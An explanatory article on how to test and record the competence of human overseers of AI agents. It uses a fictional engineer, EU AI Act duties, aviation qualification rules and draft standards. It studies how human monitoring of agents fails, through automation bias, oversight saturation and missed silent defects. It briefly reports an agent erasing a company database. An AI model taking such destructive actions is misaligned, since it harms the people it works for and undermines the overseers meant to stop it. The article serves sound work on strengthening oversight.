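# Qualification and rehearsal records for human overseers of AI systems: scope, drills and expiry

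## What is a qualification record for a human overseer of AI?

A qualification record for a human overseer of AI is a dated statement of what the overseer has trained for and shown in tests. It lists the AI system, the kind of task, any weaknesses found and the date the qualification expires. Aviation already keeps such records for some staff. For overseers of AI systems they are still mostly an idea, so an invented case is the easiest way to show their purpose.

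An engineer works at a company that runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The agent proposes changes to the company's databases, and the engineer approves or refuses each one before it takes effect. In March she passes a set of tests in which some of the proposals contain deliberate errors. In June a colleague falls ill, and her manager asks her to supervise a different agent, which issues payments to suppliers. The shift is at night, and she will have three queues of requests open at once.

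Whether she should take the shift depends on whether she has shown that she can do this kind of work, and whether she can do it now, at two in the morning, with three queues in front of her. Her results from March are relevant to the first question, though they concern databases and not payments. They can't answer the second, because even a payments specialist with an excellent record may be too tired to work. Being rested isn't enough either, since a well-rested database engineer may not know what a fraudulent invoice looks like.

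*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the same distinction in defining a human overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared for" and "in a position to" consciously monitor a system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Under this definition, a person who has to click "approve" on every item and does so without judgment is not an overseer, even though the process cannot run without the click. Baum and Laux also separate an approval gate, where nothing happens until the person acts, from a veto switch, where the system proceeds unless the person stops it. The engineer operates an approval gate in March. If the payments agent sends money unless someone objects, she operates a veto switch in June and has to notice for herself that something needs stopping. Baum and Laux use "oversight" only for the veto-switch role, though they allow that one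 person can hold both roles. In ordinary usage, the word covers the approval gate as well.

### The terms, applied to the engineer

The engineer is an *overseer*, a person whom an organisation assigns to watch an AI system's work and to correct, refuse or stop it when needed. Her work in March belongs to one *task class*, a set of supervised tasks so alike in system, stakes, types of failure, pace and tools that one test result can stand for all of them. Adding a column and adding an index to a table might fall into the same class. Payments belong to a different class because they involve a different agent that makes different mistakes, and because a backup can often reverse a bad database change but will not bring back money that has left the account.

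Her *training basis* is the instruction and supervised practice behind her qualification, such as two days of teaching about the agent's common mistakes and three weeks of approving changes beside an experienced colleague. Her tests are *drills*, scored rehearsals in which she must detect and handle a planned problem. To build a drill, an examiner places a known error, called a *seeded fault*, among the agent's outputs to see whether she catches it. The fault could be a change that deletes a column the billing software still reads.

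The *rehearsed scope* is the set of task classes and conditions that her drills have covered. She did her drills by day with a single queue, so the request in June falls outside her scope because of its hour and workload as well as its agent. Suppose too that in March she caught every change that set off a warning, but let through one that set off none and altered more rows than requested. An examiner would record this as an *observed limitation*, which is a weakness seen in training or drills.

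*Currency* is the state of having practised or retested recently enough for the qualification to count. The word comes from flying. Under *OSO 1*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance for drone operators, an operator should monitor its pilots' currency. A pilot who lapses should regain it by practising standard, contingency and emergency scenarios in a safe environment, for at least as long as the lapse lasted. The engineer has never been current in payments, but she has approved database changes every week since March, so she is probably current in that routine work. She is less clearly current in database emergencies, since ordinary approvals do not rehearse them.

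A *live capacity check*, done at the start of the work and during it, establishes whether the overseer is rested and has the time, information, tools and authority to supervise now. In June somebody would ask the engineer how long she has been awake, see whether she can open the payment logs, and decide whether three queues are too many. The result applies only to that shift, so it would make no sense to copy it into a record that stays valid for months.

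### What oversight needs in order to work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often within a larger organisation, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms.

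Two parts of this definition matter for the record. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to designate and train people for the role. Having someone present is not enough, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* against the common advice to keep "a human in the loop". Because oversight also concerns a specific task, a general qualification to oversee AI would be nearly meaningless.

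Gaube and colleagues then set out five preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to act. The table applies their preconditions to the engineer.

| Precondition | What a past test can show | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability: the relevant cues reach the overseer in time | Whether the review screen, as it stood at the test, displayed the signs of a bad output | Whether tonight's logs are complete, and arrive before the money leaves |
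| Information detection: she notices the cues | Which seeded faults she noticed and which kinds she passed over | Her alertness, and the minutes she has for each item |
| Information interpretation: she reads the cues correctly | Whether she told harmful outputs from harmless ones | Whether she knows of tonight's special circumstances, such as a month-end run of large payments |
| Oversight capability: she is able to act | Her skill in refusing, reversing and escalating | Her permissions, her grasp of the situation, her willingness to hold up a payment, a colleague who answers the phone |
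| Intervention feasibility: a workable intervention exists | Whether the stop worked in rehearsal, and how long it took | Whether a stop is still possible, and what it would cost now |

Skill cannot make up for missing information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument (a value the agent passes to one of its tools). If the engineer's screen shows "pay the May invoices" but not the account numbers, she will miss a wrong account number however skilled she is.

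Giving overseers the information does not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer and leaves a trace of its steps for people to check. Participants who had the usual long trace missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

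Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar gap between confidence and detection. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. They ran generic checks, did not produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or had such evidence and misread it. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor measure of what she catches, and a drill with seeded faults tests this more directly. This evidence is limited because the participants were writing short programs in a study, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the empirical work on oversight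 for consisting mostly of controlled studies with artificial verification tasks.

The ability to act, according to Gaube and colleagues, includes authority, relevant skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others. A drill measures skill best. Willingness is harder to measure because a drill lacks the pressure of real suppliers asking for their money. Feasibility depends on how often the overseer must step in and how much effort each intervention takes, so the three queues matter here. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce work faster than people can review it, and repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. This can begin well before reviewers miss a failure, so a night without incidents is weak evidence that the engineer is coping.

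### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who show it also discount information that contradicts the system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. The engineer makes an error of commission if the agent labels a change as safe and she approves it despite her own correct doubts. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the agent raised no warning, as she did with the extra rows in March. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. One of the twelve users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment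 said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

It is unclear how strong automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four negative studies had domain experts working on tasks from their own field, and the positive studies that did the same found much weaker effects. Many of the clearest positive results came from paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. Findings on time pressure also conflict, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes in a study of pathology. The engineer may therefore be less prone to the bias on her own databases than the laboratory results suggest, but she could not count on that with payments. Mitchell and colleagues observe that experts over-rely on AI especially in contexts slightly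 outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language.

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias and, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Being aware of the bias is a much weaker achievement than catching a fault.

### Certificates, job titles and permissions

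A company that has no qualification record will usually have other papers that look like a substitute.

A course certificate proves that someone attended, or answered questions correctly at the end. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed the available measures of competence with generative AI and pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on objective tests. The correlation was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme, and Verí warns against reading the figure as a general law, but it doesn't support certificates based on self-assessment. Objective knowledge tests do better. One 20-item test predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI more accurately than their own view of their proficiency did. But a person can know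 a good deal about language models and still grant an agent more access than its task needs, or take its report of completion as proof that the checks ran. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all the skills needed to control agents that use tools, so the certificate lacks a sound basis for this work and people designing drills have no proven test to copy.

A job title describes the work a company hired someone to do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says overseers typically come from two groups: experts in the field where the AI system works, and people trained to detect AI failures. The title "senior database engineer" is at best evidence that its holder belongs to the first group, and only for databases. In aviation maintenance, a job title is not enough to show that someone is qualified. Under the CAA's *AMC1 CAO.A.035(e) Personnel requirements*,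 an organisation should assess maintenance staff for their particular role, on the job or by examination, before it allows them to work unsupervised.

The access permission is the easiest to mistake for a qualification, because it makes the "approve" button work. An administrator can give the engineer access to the payments system in a minute. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, this gives her authority but none of the other things she needs to be able to act. The difference matters where the law requires a company to appoint competent overseers. Conversely, a fully qualified overseer without the permission can see a bad payment go out and be unable to stop it.

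The CAA keeps these facts apart in the record it expects for compliance verification engineers, who check aircraft designs against the rules. Its *AMC-ELA No 1 to 21.A.243(d) Data* lists experience and training, position in the organisation, scope of the authorisation and any expiry date as separate entries, which is practical because any one of them can change while the others stay the same. If an overseer's company promoted her and gave her access to the payments system, the scope on her record would still be database changes, by day, with one queue open.

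## Which overseers of AI systems must already be trained or qualified?

If the engineer's company is in the European Union and puts her in charge of the payments agent, the EU's AI Act requires the company to take measures to support her understanding of AI. If the agent ranked job applicants instead of paying suppliers, then from December 2027 the company would also have to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". In either case, the Act's main provisions on the people who operate and oversee AI systems (Articles 4, 14 and 26) do not require a test, a record of what those people have shown they can do, or an expiry date for their competence.

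### The general duty of AI literacy

Article 4 already applies to providers and deployers of all kinds of AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for a non-personal purpose, so the engineer's company is a deployer regardless of who built the agent. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces these definitions from Article 3 with the latest changes.

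Until 27 July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a weaker duty. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, considering what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. Under a new sentence, companies need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened small ones.

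A company can therefore satisfy Article 4 by running a good course without checking who learned anything from it. This weakens the article less than it seems to, because the old version did not define how much literacy was enough. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. These examples or objectives could encourage companies to test their staff, but would not oblige them to.

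### Overseers of high-risk systems

The Act is stricter about AI systems it classes as high-risk. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as examples. Because the classification depends largely on a system's purpose, an agent that pays suppliers probably isn't classed as high-risk, however much money it handles.

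Article 14 concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also supply the system in such a way that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
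- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The duty is to make these things possible, although this reads like the syllabus for a qualification. A provider could therefore meet the duty by supplying a clear screen, a thorough manual and a working stop button to a company whose overseers never learn to use them.

Article 26(2), set out in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support. A deployer can prove authority fairly easily by pointing to the permissions it granted, but competence is harder to prove. The article lists competence separately from training, which suggests that attending a course is not sufficient. It does not specify what an overseer must be competent at, so a recruiter who knows employment law and a data scientist who knows how the ranking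 model fails could both claim to qualify. It also does not specify how a deployer should establish competence or how recent the evidence must be. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so these decisions are largely left to the deployer.

The same article requires a deployer to keep automatically generated logs under its control from a high-risk system for at least six months, but no such minimum applies to evidence about the person overseeing the system.

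Article 14(5) comes closest to a rule for a particular task. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks a face out of a crowd, at least two people must separately verify and confirm it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Like Article 26(2), Article 14(5) does not define the necessary competence.

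The provider may also bear some responsibility for overseers' competence. Under a recital in the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider's measures are to guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the necessary competence. A software vendor could probably guarantee this for staff it has never met only by stating what they must be able to do and supplying the means to test it. Of the two articles, only the provider's mentions automation bias, though the deployer sets the overseer's hours and workload. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of responsibility asymmetric.

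No official examines the overseers in advance. The Act's conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass, covers the requirements for the system itself but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. National authorities supervise most deployers and can look into a company's choice of overseers once the system is in use, perhaps after something has gone wrong.

### When the high-risk duties begin

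Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Omnibus's recitals describe no change to the wording of Article 14 or Article 26(2). The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and these would be a good place to explain "competence".

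Many overseers will remain outside the rules after those dates. If a high-risk system is on the market before its date, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company could buy a new copy of an old hiring tool in 2029 and have no duties to its overseers under Article 26(2). The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

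Machinery is another gap. The European Union moved AI in machines out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The provisions to be matched include the section containing Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers would therefore still have to build machines that people can oversee, but the new requirements would not include the duty to assign a competent person to oversee them.

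For other products, the Commission may limit requirements where existing safety law already gives equal or better protection. The list of articles it may limit includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A hospital that uses an AI-based medical device would therefore still have to assign competent overseers, even if the Commission reduced the manufacturer's duties.

### Standards in progress

The missing definitions could come from technical standards. A company that follows a European standard the EU has formally accepted for this purpose is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by 7 October 2026. An earlier draft covered oversight together with logging and transparency, and a non-binding guide from AESIA, the Spanish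 AI supervision agency, still refers to that version.

The new draft's contents list is more concrete than the Act. It separates oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, which make different demands on a person. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, the review of oversight assignments, and training material for the people assigned. One is titled "Testing for automation bias". If the final text lets a provider run that test on volunteers, the results will show how the interface affects people in general, but not whether the person on duty accepts bad outputs. The only clause with competency requirements in its title concerns the people who review biometric matches.

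An international guide, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being developed. It was a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, and has since become a draft international standard, listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). The German consultation on it ran until 16 February 2026. The draft's full title includes the phrase "guidance for human oversight of AI systems", so even the finished document would be advice that companies don't have to follow.

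European standards bodies write competence requirements for individuals who work in AI. One draft, iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), is planned for publication in July 2027. It covers people who advise on the ethics of AI, not those who approve an agent's payments.

### A British rule for managers

Langer and colleagues note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms than the EU's Act. British defence policy goes further on qualifications, but for a different group of people.

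The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive to the ministry's own staff. Under paragraph 20, senior leaders who delegate authority over AI to commanding officers and managers must ensure that these people are competent, through suitable qualifications and experience, and have adequate resources. In the engineer's company, the rule would apply to the manager who asked her to take the night shift. It is sensible to require this of the manager, who decides who watches what, but the manager's qualifications do not enable the engineer to recognise a false invoice.

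The UK Ministry of Defence also wants the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Where a digital system gives an operator advice, staff should identify other sources of information and where they come from, to see how much the AI influences the decision. This is useful to an overseer, who would otherwise have only the system's advice to rely on.

The ministry is stricter about equipment. When it buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers planned for, then test the AI to find where its performance drops. An employer could apply the same reasoning to people and retest the engineer before moving her from quiet day shifts to busy night shifts.

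| Rule | Who must be prepared | For what | Who checks | Scope and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf | AI literacy suited to the context of use | The company arranges support and need not guarantee anyone's level | No task class, no expiry |
| AI Act, Article 26(2), from December 2027 at the earliest | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | The necessary competence, training and authority | The deployer, with national authorities able to investigate | No task class, no expiry |
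| AI Act, Article 14(5), from December 2027 | At least two people who verify a biometric match | The same, for this verification | The deployer, with national authorities able to investigate | One task, no expiry |
| JSP 936, paragraph 20 | Managers and commanding officers with delegated authority | Competence through qualifications and experience | The senior leader who delegates | Paragraph 20 sets neither |

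Pilots and reactor operators, by contrast, work under rules about how recently they must have practised.

### Developers who supervise agents

Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI agents, and ordinary programming work probably falls outside the high-risk class. The agents can still make serious mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, by three Microsoft researchers, mentions an agent from the company Replit that erased a database, the kind of accident the engineer overseeing it is meant to prevent.

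The researchers interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise such agents. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, and twelve used agents every day. The researchers selected participants by self-reported experience and agent use, then began each interview by asking what agents are and how the person used them. They excluded one person because of their answers. Even with these few questions, the researchers checked more than Article 4 now requires employers to check.

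The developers oversaw the agent by configuring it before giving it a task, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. If the engineer decides before the first request arrives that the agent may read a table but not delete it, she has already done some of her most useful oversight. A test in which she only reviews finished proposals would not measure this skill.

The developers aimed more for efficient oversight than for perfect oversight. They found the agents' code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut fails when code passes its automatic checks but is still wrong, which is the case where Dissanayake and colleagues found people weakest. It may still be reasonable for someone with many changes to review and little time. The interviews don't show how often it lets a serious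 error through, because they record what people said they did.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users, so the study's findings cannot be generalised to all developers. The researchers expect people who understand agents less well to have more trouble. If they are right, the sample was favourable, and even these experienced people in well-resourced organisations were improvising.

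### Checklists or tests

A company that wants to comply with Article 26(2) has to turn "competence" into something an auditor can examine. Langer and colleagues describe possible methods ranging from checklists to empirical tests.

A checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to overtrust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could complete it in an afternoon, but a company can tick every box while its overseers let faulty outputs through. A complete list is also difficult to write, because one can always add another requirement about an overseer's skills or shift length, and it is unclear how often to repeat the check.

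In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers check whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. A company could also compare two screens or two kinds of explanation to see which helps more. These tests produce evidence of what overseers actually do, but they take time, money and people trained in experimental methods, and results from hiring may not apply to medicine. A company would also have to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

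Both methods are hard to apply to some duties. To score an overseer's decisions, an examiner needs to know which outputs were wrong, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A decision about an invoice with an altered account number is easier to score than one about a ranking of job applicants whose fairness people dispute. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterwards defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

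They suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing overseers when a checklist gives an unclear result. This costs less than testing everyone, but an overseer can complete the training, know about automation bias and get a clear result on the checklist, yet still miss most errors. It would be better to decide by the stakes. Where one missed error could do serious or irreversible harm, the company should test the overseer even if they meet every item on the checklist. For low-stakes work that is easy to undo, a checklist may be enough.

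Testing whether one engineer notices a deleted column takes a drill with seeded faults, which is less work than the research programme that Langer and colleagues have in mind. That programme needs multiple studies to learn which of several explanation designs works best across many settings.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which Langer and colleagues cite. He argued that people are generally unable to supervise algorithms in the way such policies expect, so requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the overseer. On this view, a qualification record could make matters worse, because a certificate with a name and date is even more reassuring than a promise of human review.

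The objection depends on how badly people supervise and whether anyone would find out. The studies of coding and computer-use agents give Green some support, since participants missed errors even when they had good information, but they do not show that trained overseers would do equally badly on every task. Some systems may be well within a person's ability to supervise, while others may act too fast for anyone. The European standard seems to provide for such fast systems, since DIN lists a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

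The best reply to Green accepts his worry and adopts his remedy, which is to demand evidence that the proposed oversight works before an agency adopts the system. A drill can provide some of that evidence if people can fail it. If the company trains six capable engineers on the payments agent and all six miss most of the altered account numbers, the sensible conclusion is that the agent needs redesigning or should not make payments. The Act would support that conclusion for a high-risk system, because Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively.

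This reply works only if a failed drill can stop a deployment, and a company under pressure to launch may prefer an easier drill. It is also a defence of a stronger rule than the EU's. Article 26(2) does not require a drill, so a deployer could offer a course certificate and a job title as proof of competence unless an authority asked for more. Green's objection still applies to that kind of compliance.

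## What should the record state?

A company that tests its overseers has to record the results in a form that a manager filling a shift can use. When the engineer's colleague fell ill in June, her manager needed to see quickly what the engineer could supervise and under what conditions. One way to choose the fields is to ask what wrong decision someone might make without each one. Details that wouldn't change any decision, such as the engineer's rank among her colleagues, don't belong in the record.

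The table is the engineer's record after her drills in March. Like the engineer, every entry is fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and role | Database engineer, staff number 4127. Approves or refuses each change before it takes effect |
| AI system and version | Database agent, release 3.2, with the review screen in use in March 2026 |
| Task class | Proposed changes to the company's databases, with a backup available |
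| Powers of intervention | Can refuse a change, pause the agent and call the database administrator. Cannot restore a backup |
| Training basis | Two days of teaching on the agent's common mistakes. Three weeks of approving changes beside an experienced colleague |
| Drill dates and conditions | 16 to 18 March 2026, by day, one queue, 50 proposed changes a day on a copy of the databases. The examiner invented the faults. She knew it was a test |
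| Drill scores | Faulty changes stopped: 10 of 10 destructive deletions, 10 of 10 wrong permissions, 7 of 10 silent data corruptions. Sound changes stopped by mistake: 12 of 120 |
| Failed attempts | None. These were her first drills |
| Observed limitation | Approved three silent corruptions without opening the comparison of rows before and after the change. One of them altered more rows than requested |
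| Restriction | A second reviewer must also approve any change that could silently corrupt data, meaning any change that rewrites, moves or converts stored data. Ends when she passes a new drill on silent corruption |
| Assessor | Examiner from another department who did not train her. The head of risk, who took no part in the training or drills, granted the qualification |
| Expiry | 30 September 2026, or earlier if the agent's model, its permissions or the review screen changes |
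| What the record does not show | Whether she can supervise another agent, work at night, watch several queues or handle a database emergency. Whether she is fit to work on a given day |

### Person, system and task

The role in the first row matters as much as the name. A manager who saw only the engineer's name and job title might move her from an approval gate to a veto switch, for which she has had no drills.

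The row lists the system and version so that a manager doesn't rely on her March results after the supplier has replaced the model behind the agent. The new model could make different mistakes under the same product name. The row also includes the review screen because a redesign could hide the signs she learned to look for. The US Air Force has a similar rule for air battle managers, who direct military aircraft by radar and radio. Air Education and Training Command's *Battle Management Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2022) requires a new evaluation for anyone who transfers from a unit without similar equipment, even if the job is the same.

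The task class would have warned the manager in June that payments were outside the engineer's qualification.

The record states how the engineer can intervene, so that the company doesn't count on an action she cannot take. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists what a reviewer might need to be able to do in practice, including stopping the process, asking for more information and withdrawing the agent's authority. It adds that a reviewer who may reject outputs but must clear several hundred by the end of the day works under different conditions from one who has time to disagree. The engineer can pause the agent but cannot restore a backup, so the company needs a database administrator on call in case she approves a bad deletion at a weekend.

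The training basis is useful when a course turns out to be wrong. If the trainers discover that they described a safeguard the agent no longer has, the company can find everyone who took the course instead of leaving them on duty with a false belief. However, this row cannot replace the drill scores. ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It defines a qualification as "demonstrated education, training or work experience", and competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. A company could therefore call the engineer qualified in the ISO sense without ever testing her.

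### Drill results and failed attempts

The engineer caught 27 of the 30 seeded faults, or 90%. If the record contained only this figure, the company might let her approve every kind of change alone. The separate counts show that all three misses were silent corruptions, which leave a database running normally with wrong data in it. She also stopped 12 sound changes, which matters for urgent work because a mistaken refusal can cause a harmful delay. The record gives counts because 7 of 10 and 700 of 1,000 are the same percentage but very different amounts of evidence.

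An average can also hide a failure that ought to disqualify someone. Air Education and Training Command deals with this by designating critical areas, such as safety of flight and aircraft emergencies. A candidate who fails one of these fails the whole evaluation, whatever their other grades, but one who fails a non-critical area can still qualify, usually with additional training. The engineer's company had to decide whether to treat silent corruption as critical. It could have done so and failed her, but it decided that a second reviewer could make up for her weakness in that area, which is reasonable only while second reviewers are available.

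The drill conditions show how widely the result applies. On the Air Force's form, the examiner must state whether the mission was live or simulated, who took part and what equipment problems arose. An examiner who cannot observe a required skill on the job may test it on a training device or by oral questions, but must record the reason and the method. For the engineer, the equivalent details are the daytime hours, the single queue and the copied databases. It also helps to record whether the examiner invented the faults or recreated them from a past incident.

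The record should include failed attempts because people sometimes pass by luck. Suppose an overseer catches only half of silent corruptions, and the pass mark is 8 out of 10. She has about a 5% chance of passing a single drill. If she can take five drills, each with new faults, and learns nothing between them, her chance of passing at least one is about 25%. A record of only the pass would make her look the same as someone who passed the first time.

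The Air Force's form keeps both scores when a candidate fails a written examination and passes the next one. Its example is 78/96, with a pass mark of 85%. Such a history can be good evidence if the candidate had more training in between, so the dates matter too. The engineer had no failed attempts, and her record contains the word "None" because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

### Limitations and restrictions

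The record of an observed limitation should describe what the overseer did. "Weak on data integrity" would give a trainer little to work with, but the engineer can practise correcting her habit of approving changes without opening the row comparison. If the record describes that habit, the company might also decide to put the comparison on the main screen so that nobody has to open it.

Knowing about a person's weakness helps only if it changes how they work. Under the Air Force's rules, a restriction must specify which operations need supervision and what the person must do to have it lifted. The restriction goes first in the comments on the form.

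The engineer's restriction is that a second reviewer must check any change that could silently corrupt data. Because she lacks the skill to judge which changes these are, her record defines them by what they do to stored data. Software can recognise most of them and send them to a second reviewer automatically.

The second reviewer adds very little if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each missed 3 in 10 silent corruptions and their misses were unrelated, about 9 in 100 would get past both. If neither opened the row comparison, their misses would tend to overlap. Each might also leave the checking to the other. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between its two designated overseers. The engineer's second reviewer should therefore open the row comparison and decide before seeing her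 answer.

### Assessor, expiry and limits

If the engineer's trainer also examined her, he would have a reason to pass her, because her failure would reflect badly on his teaching. Her manager would also have a reason to pass her if the shift were short of staff. The draft standard that ISO (2025) circulated before the final edition addresses both conflicts. Examiners may not test people they have trained unless the certification body can show how it controls the conflict. Those who decide whether to grant the certificate must have taken no part in the training or examination. A small company with nobody this independent could borrow an examiner and note any remaining connection in the record.

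An independent examiner can still be a poor one. In the Air Force, a second examiner sometimes watches an evaluation to check whether the first identifies the errors and awards the right grade. If the first does badly, the second takes over as the examiner of record. A reviewing officer who disagrees with a grade can write an objection on the form but cannot change the grade. The engineer's company would do well to copy the rule against changing grades, since otherwise a manager who needed her on the rota could turn a fail into a pass.

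The company might also want an AI system to score the drills. The ISO draft allows certification bodies to use AI if subject experts validate its results and people oversee it. These checks are especially important here because a scoring system built on the same model as the database agent might miss the same faults.

The expiry date prevents a manager from relying on a skill that may have faded, and the triggers cover changes that happen before that date. The September date is only an example, because the right interval depends on how quickly the skill and the system change. The Air Force's evaluations remain valid until the end of the seventeenth month after the month of the test, so a pass in March 2026 would expire at the end of August 2027. An AI supplier could replace its model several times in that period.

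The final row covers what a manager might assume when the record leaves something out. If the record had not mentioned night work, the manager in June might have assumed it was fine.

### Comparison with existing documents

Together, the three documents in the table below contain most of the fields for a record of this kind, although none of them was designed for that purpose.

| Field | Template by Gaube and colleagues | Certificate under the ISO draft | AF Form 8, used by Air Education and Training Command |
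|---|---|---|---|
| Person and role | Roles, with no named individual's results | Name, unique identification, scope | Name, identification number, crew position |
| System and task | Both in detail, with the system's known failure modes | Scope, and the version of the certification scheme where relevant | Type of equipment, description of the mission |
| Powers of intervention | Authority and types of intervention | No separate entry | No separate entry |
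| Training basis | Competencies the role needs | No separate entry | Additional training after the evaluation |
| Scores and failed attempts | No | In the certification body's files | Both on the form |
| Limitations and restrictions | Those of the system and the organisation | Limitations, where applicable | Errors, restrictions and how to lift them |
| Assessor | No | Certification body | Examiner and two further officers |
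| Expiry | No | Date | Month and year |
| What the document does not show | No | No | Only skills that the examiner tested by another method |

To document an oversight arrangement with the template, a company describes the task, the AI system, the overseers and their organisation, then how the overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. It does this separately for people who watch outputs in real time, people who look for trends over weeks, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The template would help the engineer's company decide what the overseer of its database agent must be able to do, and her record would then show whether she can do it.

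An ISO certificate can leave out the scores because it serves a different reader, such as an employer who has never met the holder and wants assurance from an outside body. The draft is more useful on what happens after a certificate is issued. A certification body can suspend the certificate, and if the holder does not resolve the problem in time, the body must withdraw it or reduce its scope. The engineer's company also needs the option to reduce scope. If her next drill shows that she has started to miss wrong permissions, it can remove permissions from her scope and let her continue with the rest. For renewal, the draft requires an impartial assessment of continued competence, and a declaration by the holder is not enough.

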